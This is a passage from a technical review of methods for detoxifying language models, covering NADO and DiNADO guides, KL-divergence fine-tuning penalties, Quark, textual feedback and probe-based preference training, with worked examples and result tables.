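The true $R$ always meets this consistency condition, but a neural network's separate predictions may not. Suppose the guide predicts 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10 for the three tokens but 0.85 for the prompt. The token predictions imply 0.78 for the prompt. The consistency loss is the KL divergence between these two prompt probabilities, here 0.017. The program multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the cross-entropy. Meng and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for translation and 1.0 for writing sentences with required keywords.

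The consistency loss also has a practical benefit, because it involves the guide's estimates for every token in the vocabulary. The guide outputs all these estimates at once, which avoids running it thousands of times per step. But each sampled text contains only one next token at each step, so the cross-entropy directly trains only that token's estimate. In the keyword test, text generated with a guide trained without the consistency loss kept including the keywords as training went on, but its quality suffered from overfitting. Adding the loss made quality much more stable. The 2024 toxicity paper gives only the cross-entropy as the guide's loss, so it's unclear whether those experiments used the consistency loss.

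### Why the samples should come from the model itself

The argument that cross-entropy recovers $R$ holds only if the current model wrote the continuations. Training on texts from elsewhere, such as the abusive forum in the earlier example, teaches the guide the wrong probabilities and can even reverse the adjustment. If the guide learned 0.5 for "strict" instead of the correct 0.90, it would lower the token's probability from 0.300 to 0.227 instead of raising it to 0.346.

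The steering formula is older than NADO. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derived it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \text{acceptable}) \;\propto\; P(\text{acceptable} \mid y_{\le i})\; P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

They also trained their guide on every unfinished version of each text. For poetry and topic control, they used 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2, the model they were steering. Almost none of those texts contained a correct rhyming couplet, but separate guides for metre, rhyme and sentence endings raised the success rate from 0% to 44%. Splitting a rare property into more common parts might help with rare kinds of toxicity too, though multiplying the separate predictions assumes that the parts are independent.

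To translate transcripts of casual Spanish conversations into formal English, however, Yang and Klein trained the guide on an outside collection of sentences labelled for formality. Meng and colleagues repeated this test with NADO. They used the FUDGE formality classifier as the oracle and trained the new guide on 80,000 translations sampled from the translation model, compared with about 105,000 outside examples for FUDGE.

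| Method | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO | 20.84 | 0.54 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the gain of nearly three BLEU points to the match between the guide's training data and the model. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the match, because the guides also differed in other ways. The NADO guide's input included the Spanish source, while the FUDGE guide's input was only the English. NADO also trained on translations of conversations from the same collection as the test data, and it used the consistency loss. Training one guide design separately on each kind of data would settle the question, but neither paper reports such a test.

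The keyword tests show that a guide can improve control without making the text worse. On CommonGen, where a model must write a sensible sentence that includes several given words, NADO raised the share of required words included from 87.0% to 97.1% and BLEU from 23.5 to 30.8. Human raters scored its sentences slightly higher overall than those of a fine-tuned GPT-2, at 2.47 against 2.37 out of 3.

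Toxicity is harder to predict token by token. When Meng and colleagues used a guide to steer Llama-7B without fine-tuning it, the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen fell from 23.0% to 14.4%. An exact guide with a hard constraint would have reduced it to zero, because the classifier used as the oracle also scored the outputs. The guide's errors therefore let through well over half of the toxic text it should have blocked.

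### How the guide's errors add up over a text

Meng and colleagues prove two bounds on the damage that guide errors can do. Both assume that every estimate is within a factor $c$ of the truth, so that $\hat{R}/R$ always lies between $1/c$ and $c$. Let $q$ be the distribution that results from steering with the guide. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q) < (2L+2) \ln c$$

The proof looks at the rescaling that makes the token probabilities add up to 1. At each token, the rescaling factor can be wrong by up to $c^2$, which contributes at most $2 \ln c$, and there are $L$ tokens. Errors at the start and end of the text contribute another $\ln c$ each. If the guide meets the consistency condition exactly, no rescaling is necessary. The $L$ token terms disappear and the bound becomes

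$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q) < 2 \ln c$$

For 32 tokens and estimates within 10% of the truth ($c = 1.1$), the limits are 6.29 nats without consistency and 0.19 nats with it.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit of consistency for short texts, because the first bound is very loose. Under the same assumption, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities with a limited range, shows that each token contributes at most $(\ln c)^2/2$. The total is then at most $L (\ln c)^2/2$, or 0.145 nats here, which is below the limit of 0.19 for a consistent guide. Consistency matters more for longer texts and worse guides. At 1,000 tokens, the tighter limit grows to 4.5 nats, while the limit for a consistent guide remains 0.19. At 32 tokens with $c = 1.5$, the limits are 2.6 nats without consistency and 0.81 with it.

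*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which errors build up with length. A model chooses among three symbols with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it never contains the third. The guide is exact except that it overestimates $R$ by a small factor whenever the latest symbol is the first one. If that factor is 1.1, the steered model picks the first symbol 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over 32 symbols. Over 1,000 symbols, the first appears about 524 times instead of 500, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 16. Every text still meets the constraint, so the error distorts the style of the output without making it less acceptable.

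They also prove that errors don't grow with length if the guide gives the exact probability of satisfying a different constraint, which agrees with NADO's second bound. A guide that learns its estimates separately isn't guaranteed to have this property.

All these bounds assume that the guide's predictions are within some factor of the true values, which is demanding when those values are small. Predicting 0.93 instead of 0.98 for "friendly" is an error of a factor of 1.05, but predicting 0.15 instead of 0.10 for "useless", also an error of 0.05, is a factor of 1.5. The second error raises the target probability of "useless" from 2.6% to 3.8%. A finished toxic text has $R = 0$, and no positive estimate is within any factor of zero, so strictly the bounds don't cover a neural guide that always outputs positive numbers. The bounds show how errors combine, but we can't use them to certify that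 a particular guide is safe.

Some methods can compensate for errors in the guide by changing how they generate text. Rohatgi and colleagues let the program delete tokens as well as add them, so that it can undo an opening that turns out badly. Zhao and colleagues keep many unfinished texts in parallel, copy the promising ones and use the true score of each finished text in the final weighting. Both methods require more computation. They also produce whole texts, while the penalty in fine-tuning needs the target probability of every candidate token, so they won't work in the loop as they are.

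### Weaknesses that DiNADO set out to repair

In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe several problems with the original guide and propose a new design. Two of the researchers had worked on NADO.

One problem concerns the optional warm-up on acceptable examples. This stage adjusts the steered distribution, and that distribution depends only on the ratios between the guide's estimates. Estimates of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10 give exactly the same target as 0.49, 0.45 and 0.05. The warm-up therefore can't determine the overall scale, and the guide may begin its main training with badly scaled estimates. DiNADO splits each estimate into two parts:

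$$\hat{R}(x, y_{\le i}) = b(x, y_{<i})\; r(x, y_{\le i})$$

Here $r$ compares the candidate tokens with each other and has a fixed total or maximum, while $b$ sets the scale. The warm-up trains only $r$. On CommonGen, with a small GPT-2 as the guide, this raised BLEU after the warm-up from 15.1 to 17.2. For Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model that was already good at the task, the gain was only 0.3 points. Meng and colleagues describe no warm-up in the toxicity experiments, so this problem probably didn't affect those experiments.

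The split also allows DiNADO-Hard to enforce consistency exactly, by calculating each scale $b$ from the previous one. This works poorly if the first estimate is too high. In the manager example, starting from 0.95 instead of 0.78 would force the estimates for "friendly" and "strict" up to 1.19 and 1.10, which are impossible as probabilities. DiNADO-Soft predicts the scale separately at every step and keeps the consistency loss. With guides of the same size on CommonGen, the hard version scored 28.9 BLEU, the original NADO 30.8 and the soft version 31.6. Exact consistency stops errors from growing with length, but here it also made the estimates worse.

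Training is also harder when toxic labels are rare. Lu and colleagues show that the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the guide, becomes very noisy when the guide's estimate is close to 0 or 1 and the label contradicts it. If the guide gives text a 0.99 probability of being non-toxic and the text is toxic, the slope of the loss with respect to the estimate is 100. This overstates the problem for a guide whose last layer is a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a network's output into a probability. The sigmoid's own slope cancels the large factor, so the signal reaching the rest of the network is never larger than 1. A sigmoid doesn't fix the shortage of toxic examples, though. If 1% of continuations are toxic, 32 samples will contain no toxic text for 72% of prompts.

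The remedy is to collect distinct samples and weight each by its probability under the current model. With four samples per prompt on CommonGen, DiNADO-Soft included 96.7% of the required words with this weighting and 92.7% without it, while NADO included 87.4%. NADO needed 32 samples to reach 97.6%.

The weighting may not transfer to open-ended text. It works when a few short answers account for most of the probability, because repeated sampling finds nearly all of them and the weights restore their proportions. With 32-token continuations, almost every sample is already distinct, so the weights count each text's probability a second time. The shortcut of weighting an existing corpus has the same kind of error.

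The last problem is that a guide made of a few extra layers may lack the capacity to predict what a much larger model is about to write. DiNADO-Merge replaces the separate guide with an adjusted copy of the language model, trained to represent $q$ directly. It calculates $r$ from the ratio between the copy's token probabilities and those of the original. The copy can use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Only the scale $b$ needs an extra predictor, which can be discarded after training. On formal translation with GPT-2 Large, training all of the copy's weights gave 21.6 BLEU and a formality of 0.60, compared with 20.8 and 0.53 for NADO.

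In a detoxification loop, this design would combine training the guide and fine-tuning the model, because the trained guide is already a less toxic language model. Lu and colleagues tested the design only on keywords and formality, where the oracle's target is fairly common or easy to recognise.

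## Fine-tuning the model against the guide

With a trained guide, the program can estimate the target probability of every possible next token. It then fine-tunes the current model on this loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on the training text. The second compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the target at every position in that text. Only $p$ changes during this step, while $q$ stays fixed. (Meng and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign. This must be a slip, because minimising it would make the training text less likely.)

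The penalty needs no new samples during fine-tuning, but what it measures depends on the training text. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the average of the second sum over texts sampled from $p$. If the training texts are the model's own samples, the penalty therefore estimates this divergence. If they come from elsewhere, such as forum comments, the penalty also includes divergence after openings that the model would rarely produce.

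### The order of the KL divergence

To find the target, the program holds $p$ fixed and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. To train the model, it holds $q$ fixed and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. The training penalty stays finite even with a hard constraint, because a neural guide's estimates are always above zero.

In the example of the prompt "Our new manager is", the two orders give these results for the hard target:

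| Next token | Current model, $p$ | Target, $q$ | Term in $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ | Term in $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.500 | 0.628 | −0.114 | 0.143 |
| strict | 0.300 | 0.346 | −0.043 | 0.050 |
| useless | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.411 | −0.053 |
| Total | | | 0.254 | 0.140 |

With the training order, the whole penalty comes from "useless", which the model uses nearly eight times as often as the target does. How strongly training changes each token's raw score, the number the network outputs before converting scores to probabilities, also depends on the slope of the penalty with respect to that score. For "useless", the slope is 0.36 with $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ and 0.17 with the other order, so the training order lowers the toxic token's score about twice as strongly.

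It also makes the penalty more sensitive to the guide's smallest estimates. If the guide's estimate of the satisfaction probability after "useless" were 0.001 instead of 0.10, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ would rise from 0.254 to 1.149, but $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ only from 0.140 to 0.222. An overconfident guide can therefore greatly reduce the probability of a harmless token that it wrongly associates with toxicity.

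Both orders are minimised when $p = q$, so the choice matters only when the model can't match the target exactly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for a target of the same form, which keeps only correct mathematical proofs and preserves their relative probabilities. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ penalises the model for writing what the target excludes but hardly penalises it for leaving out some of what the target allows, so the model becomes more reliable but less varied. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ preserves more variety but leaves more probability on outputs the target excludes. For detoxification, losing variety seems preferable to producing toxic text, but it could mean that the model avoids some harmless subjects altogether. Meng and colleagues report no comparison of the two orders.

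### Why the target has to stay fixed

Meng and colleagues found that training was usually unstable when the reference distribution, which comes second, contained trainable weights. They don't explain why, but the order alone is probably not the cause. If $q$ is fixed and comes first, the slope for each token's raw score is $p - q$, which never exceeds 1. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, describe a method that trains in this order and got its best results that way. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the solution to a problem.

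A more likely cause is that the target is itself computed from the model, as $p$ times $\hat{R}$, rescaled. If training could change $p$ in both places, the penalty would become

$$\ln \Big(\sum_v p_v \hat{R}_v\Big) - \sum_v p_v \ln \hat{R}_v$$

where $v$ runs over the candidate tokens. This is zero whenever all the probability is on one token, even if that token is "useless". For a hostile prompt after which the model chose "useless" 90% of the time and each alternative 5% of the time, training on this penalty would make "useless" *more* likely. With $q$ fixed, it becomes less likely.

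Recent self-distillation experiments also show that training can fail when the target follows the model too closely. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when the model being trained was also its own teacher, small random changes compounded until training diverged. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, while moving the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at every step ruined both.

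A target can also become too old. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a frozen teacher was stable but did worse than one that slowly followed a moving average of the student's weights. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and averaged its scores over five benchmarks. A teacher that moved 5% at every step gave 65.3, while one that made an equivalent jump every ten steps and stayed fixed in between gave 71.8. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9, and never replacing it gave 71.9. These are different tasks, and a slowly moving target can work too, but Wang and colleagues' results support fixing $q$ within a round and recomputing it for the next.

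### What λ trades

The ordinary loss pulls the model towards the training corpus and the penalty pulls it towards the target, so the model settles somewhere between them. Suppose the corpus continues "Our new manager is" with "friendly" 30% of the time, "strict" 20% and "useless" 50%. If training ran until the loss stopped falling, the probability of "useless" would depend on $\lambda$ as follows:

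| $\lambda$ | Probability of "useless" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| No limit (the target) | 0.03 |

The current model gives "useless" a probability of 0.20, so plain fine-tuning on this corpus makes the model much more toxic, and $\lambda = 1$ does little more than prevent this increase. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 gains only two percentage points. The ordinary loss rises steeply when the model gives a very low probability to a token that is common in the corpus, so it penalises the last part of the change most heavily.

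A large $\lambda$ also magnifies the guide's mistakes, because the model copies the target even where the guide is wrong. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 in the main detoxification test and to 10 when they mixed toxic and general text. They also measured the trade-off between toxicity and commonsense reasoning at six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 40.

### Different penalties for different text

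A guide trained on continuations of toxic prompts has learned little about encyclopedia articles. If the program applies its penalty to both, errors in the estimates for encyclopedia text can alter the model where there was no toxicity to remove. The adaptive version of the loss therefore depends on where the training text came from:

$$\text{toxicity data: } L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \qquad\qquad \text{general text: } L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

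Here $p_0$ is the original model, and the penalty on general text is the preserving regulariser. The target $q$ changes from round to round, but $p_0$ doesn't, so the penalty always compares the current model with the original. This requires the original model's token probabilities, which the program can get by running a frozen copy. The penalty doesn't limit changes on toxicity data, so it protects only the abilities needed to predict the general text.

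Meng and colleagues tested this on a corpus of equal parts ToxiGen and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and with the average score on four commonsense reasoning tests. They measured toxicity as the percentage of ToxiGen continuations that the classifier labelled toxic.

| Method | Llama-7B: toxicity | MMLU | Common sense | Falcon-7B: toxicity | MMLU | Common sense |
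|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Filtering the corpus | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| Steering with NADO | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Loop, toxicity penalty on all text | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| Loop, adaptive version | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

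For Llama-7B, applying the toxicity penalty to all text reduced toxicity the most but lowered the MMLU score by 4.7 points. Random guessing scores about 25 on this four-option test, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The adaptive version lowered the score by only 1.2 points, and its reduction in toxicity was just 0.6 points smaller. This is a good trade-off, and it fits the explanation that the guide's estimates were poor on Wikipedia text.

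Falcon-7B shows the same pattern on the commonsense tests, dropping 4.3 points with the plain version and 1.6 with the adaptive one. Its MMLU scores are much less informative because the original model scored only about two points above guessing. Both models still lost some general ability with the adaptive version. Wikitext is only one kind of general text, so a developer would want the preserving regulariser to cover other kinds too, including code and conversations.

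### Learning from toxic text without writing it

A model that moderates comments has to recognise toxic text, and the obvious training data contains a lot of it. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on Jigsaw's labelled comments to test whether the penalty could let the model learn to recognise toxicity without learning to produce it. They turned each example into a sentence that quoted the comment and gave its label, so the ordinary loss trained the model to write the comments as well as the labels. They trained the guide on the model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, labelled by Perspective.

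To measure recognition, they asked the model whether a comment had a given label and calculated the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen comment with the label scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Average toxicity of generated text | Classification ROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.315 | 0.910 |
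| Ordinary loss on comments and labels | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| The same, with the toxicity penalty | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Ordinary loss on the labels only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

Plain fine-tuning improved classification but made the model more toxic. Fine-tuning with the penalty made the model less toxic than the original and kept almost 90% of the improvement in classification. The two aims are compatible because a sentence calling a comment toxic is not itself toxic. The penalty can lower the probability of an insult inside the comment without changing the probability of the label.

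The last row weakens the practical case for the penalty, though. Training on the labels alone gave the best classifier and left toxicity unchanged, without a guide. A developer who only wants a classifier should train on the labels alone. The penalty is useful when the model has to learn from the toxic text itself, or when the developer also wants it to become less toxic.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran a similar experiment with the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, which supports the first half of the Jigsaw result. Their penalty, which came from a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity), reduced the share only to 35%. With 100 test prompts and one training run, the drop from 38% to 35% could easily be due to chance.

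The weaker result may also be due to the kind of penalty. The probe gives one toxicity score for the model's averaged internal activity, and the model can lower that score by changing this activity without changing what it writes. The loop's penalty acts directly on the output probabilities and gives a target for each token.

### How much better is the loop than reinforcement learning?

In the mixed-corpus test, the adaptive loop produced lower toxicity than reinforcement learning, by 1.0 point on Llama-7B and 2.5 points on Falcon-7B. In the five-round test on ToxiGen alone, the gap for Llama-7B was 1.3 points. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and one continuation per prompt, the difference between two toxicity percentages has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the Falcon result is clearly larger than chance and the Llama results are borderline. The loop's advantages of 0.1 to 0.7 points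 on the ability tests are too small to mean much. Meng and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary between runs.

The baseline was also simple. It used plain policy gradient, which samples a text, scores it and makes all its tokens more likely in proportion to the score. The reward was the classifier's confidence that the text was acceptable. Reinforcement learning for language models usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, and many methods also limit the size of each update. The description of the baseline mentions neither. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that without such a penalty, the objective does nothing to preserve the variety of the original model's output. The adaptive loop had this protection on half of its corpus. When it used the toxicity penalty on the whole corpus instead, it scored 3.2 points below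 reinforcement learning on MMLU with Llama. A fair test would give both methods a preserving penalty.

Meng and colleagues write that they sampled 32 continuations for each prompt "in the evaluation set" and then updated the model. If they did train the baseline on the evaluation prompts, this could have improved its results and made the comparison understate the loop's advantage.

The paper leaves out preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It justifies this by claiming that using the toxicity score directly as a reward is much more effective, but gives no results to support the claim. Wehner and Fritz reduced toxic replies from 23% to 11% with preference optimisation, so the method would have been worth including.

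The methods are also more closely related than the comparison suggests. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model at the start of the round, then for a hard constraint the penalty at each position is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) - \sum_v p_v \ln \hat{R}_v + \text{constant}$$

The first part keeps the model near its starting point, and the second rewards tokens that the guide predicts will lead to an acceptable text. This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the satisfaction probability. The loop adds more detailed feedback, because the guide scores every candidate token at every position. Plain policy gradient gets one score for a 32-token text and needs many samples to work out which token was responsible. The extra detail should make learning more efficient as long as the guide is accurate, but the experiments don't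 establish that the loop would beat a well-built reinforcement learning method.

### Fine-tuning or leaving the guide in place

The trained guide could also steer the model during generation. Like other steering methods, this would slow generation and leave the model itself unchanged. The slowdown would be moderate because the NADO guide in these experiments has a quarter as many layers as Llama-7B, so it would add roughly a quarter to the computation for each token.

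Fine-tuning avoids both drawbacks and can also treat different kinds of text differently. A guide that is always on changes answers to exam questions as well as replies to hateful prompts. This probably explains why steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.0 points, while the adaptive loop lowered it by only 1.2. On Falcon-7B, both methods reached 7.3% toxicity, but the loop preserved more general ability.

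A developer can change the strength of steering or switch it off at any time, while changing $\lambda$ means training the model again. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, argue that fine-tuning takes too many resources to repeat for every new attribute and can make text less fluent and less varied. They instead propose a guide that can calculate a satisfaction probability exactly, without learning to predict it from labelled samples.

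The program uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model. At each position, this model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. The program trains the hidden Markov model once to imitate the main model's output. For each attribute, it then trains a simple classifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text to estimate the probability that the text is acceptable.

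With these two simplifications, the program can account for every possible continuation by working backwards from the end:

$$B_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\, \bar{w}(z')\, B_{t+1}(z')$$

$B_t(z)$ is the expected product of the remaining weights if the model is in state $z$ at position $t$, and it equals 1 at the end of the text. $\bar{w}(z')$ is the average weight of the tokens that state $z'$ produces.

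Suppose there are two states, calm and hostile, with average weights of 0.99 and 0.60. At each token, a calm state stays calm 90% of the time, and a hostile state stays hostile 70% of the time. With one token left, $B$ is 0.951 for calm and 0.717 for hostile. With two left, it is 0.890 and 0.584. These four sums cover all of the roughly one billion two-token continuations possible with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

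During generation, the program estimates which state the text is in, averages $B$ accordingly and multiplies by the weights of the tokens already written. The result replaces the guide's estimate in the steering formula. Because the program can calculate the $B$ values in advance, the method added only about 10% to the time per token in Weng and colleagues' measurements. Training the weights for a new attribute took seconds.

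The calculation is exact only for the hidden Markov model, which is a crude copy of the main model. The token weights also ignore context, so "useless" gets the same weight in an insult as in "useless at golf but kind to everyone". The hidden Markov model has 1,024 hidden states, so its current state can carry at most 10 bits of information about everything written so far.

In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2026), Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues show how much this loses. In a sentence about firing someone, changing "coach" to "employee" barely altered the hidden Markov model's predictions, although "season" should have become much less likely. They instead use the main model to read the text so far, with a small added layer that predicts the hidden state from the main model's internal activity. The hidden Markov model only looks ahead. This makes the predictions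 more sensitive to context and adds about 14% to generation time, but the bottleneck and the context-free weights remain.

These guides are alternatives to the loop, but they could also work inside it, because they supply an estimate for every candidate token, which is all that the target $q$ requires. The program would have to retrain the hidden Markov model whenever fine-tuning changed the main model, losing the advantage of training it only once. Neither paper on these guides tests this combination.

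## Other training signals used in the same kind of loop

In the NADO loop, only the guide trains on the current model's samples, while the main model learns from a training corpus and the target distribution. Several other methods also sample, score and fine-tune, but they use a different signal, and most train the main model directly on its own samples.

### Quark: ranking the model's own samples

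In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large to write text at a requested level of toxicity. They added five "reward tokens" to its vocabulary, one for each level.

Each round starts with the current model continuing 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the best reward token in front of each prompt. (In the first round, the original model does this without a token.) Perspective scores the continuations, and the program adds them to a pool that also keeps the samples from earlier rounds. It then sorts the whole pool by score, cuts it into five groups of equal size and puts each group's reward token in front of its texts. Finally, the model trains on texts from all five groups in equal proportion. For a text $y$ from group $k$, with reward token $r_k$, the loss is

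$$L = -\ln p(y \mid x, r_k) + \beta \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, r_k, y_{<i})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second penalises distance from the original model, $p_0$, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.05.

The model trains even on the most toxic group, because it learns what the reward tokens mean from the contrast between groups. When the trained model is used, the program always puts the best token in front of the prompt. The choice of token also matters during sampling, where using random reward tokens raised the average score of the most toxic continuation in 25 from 0.194 to 0.286.

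A model trained this way can still write toxic text if someone puts the token for the most toxic outputs in front of a prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the weights for the bad tokens before releasing the model, but they don't claim this removes the behaviour completely. The NADO loop doesn't create tokens that can be used this way.

Quark's target resembles the one in the NADO loop. Without the KL penalty, and with enough training, the model's output after the best token would follow

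$$p(y \mid x, r_5) \;\propto\; D(y \mid x)\, C_5(x, y)$$

where $D$ is the distribution of texts in the pool and $C_5$ is 1 for texts in the best group and 0 for all others. This is the hard-constraint target with "in the best fifth" in place of "below the toxicity threshold". Quark learns it from examples alone, so it needs no guide and can't inherit a guide's errors. But each example contains only one next token per position, while the guide supplies a target for every candidate.

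Quark can also reuse old samples, because a finished text has the same toxicity whichever model wrote it, while the guide needs fresh samples whenever the model changes.

Sorting also removes the need for a threshold. In a pool of five texts scoring 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the text scoring 0.10 would get the best token. After cleaner samples arrived, the same text might fall into a middle group. The standard therefore rises as the model improves, and every group always has examples. But once most texts are harmless, small differences in score decide the groups, and many of those differences are probably classifier errors.

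The program ranks texts from all prompts together, so prompts that usually lead to toxic text probably contribute few texts to the best group. The model would then get few examples of good replies to the hardest prompts.

### Quark's results

Lu and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 non-toxic web prompts and on story ideas from WritingPrompts, a dataset they hadn't used in training. They compared Quark with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, and the perplexity on web prompts. Perplexity is lower when a larger GPT-2 model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent.

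| Method | Toxicity, web prompts | Toxicity, story prompts | Perplexity, web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| Steering with DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

Quark removed most of the measured toxicity and raised perplexity only slightly. It also reduced toxicity on story prompts, which shows that the model didn't just learn to handle one kind of prompt.

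The advantage over PPO on web prompts is less certain. With 10,000 prompts, the gap of 0.009 is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, and two runs of the same method could differ by that much.

Human ratings also show a smaller advantage. On web prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied on these prompts, each rated less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons. On story prompts, raters found Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%. The paper says human raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative, which overstates the web results.

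### Words instead of reward tokens

A model has to learn what a new reward token means during training. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept Quark's loop but replaced the tokens with ordinary phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They also used GPT-2 Large and 16 rounds. The probability that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic fell to 0.004, with a perplexity of 12.3.

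They rescored Quark's published model with the version of Perspective available in 2023, and its toxicity came out at 0.018 instead of 0.035 because the service had changed. This affects their claim that the new method reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, since the PPO figure still came from the 2022 version. The comparison with the rescored Quark model is fairer, and it shows a 45% reduction in the average score of the most toxic continuation in 25, from 0.148 to 0.082.

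The feedback can also come from another language model. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort a chatbot's replies into four fixed categories of helpfulness and harm, and training on these labels halved the share of harmful replies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo instead wrote free-form comments on summaries, training on the comments produced no improvement. It sometimes contradicted itself when commenting on the same summary, which suggests that a simple but consistent signal is more useful here than a detailed one.

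### Probes on internal activity

A probe classifies the model's internal activity instead of its text. Wehner and Fritz built theirs by having Gemma 3 1B reply to toxic comments, averaging the activity of one layer over each reply, and training a simple classifier on 500 of these averages. A text classifier supplied the labels, so the probe learned to predict that classifier's output from the model's activity.

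They then used the probe for preference training. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, $y^+$, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one, $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model on such pairs with the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

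where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. The loss starts at 0.693, when the model still equals the original. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers it to 0.626.

The next table compares this with their test, mentioned earlier, of a probe penalty in ordinary fine-tuning. It shows the share of toxic replies after each kind of training. The share was 0.23 before preference training and 0.22 before fine-tuning. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for newly trained probes, a measure of how well they could detect toxicity after the training.

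| Training | Toxic replies | Accuracy of retrained probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training with a text classifier | 0.11 | 0.770 |
| Preference training with one probe | 0.14 | 0.926 |
| Preference training with ten probes | 0.15 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a one-probe penalty | 0.35 | 0.973 |

Preference training worked with either signal, while the probe penalty barely helped. With the penalty, the model can reduce its loss by changing only its internal activity, which it can't do in preference training because the probe only ranks finished replies.

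Another problem was that the probe had learned from the model's activity while it was writing replies, but the penalty measured activity while the model was processing other people's comments. A stronger penalty didn't reliably help. When Wehner and Fritz averaged ten probes and raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000, the share of toxic replies rose from 0.36 to 0.38.

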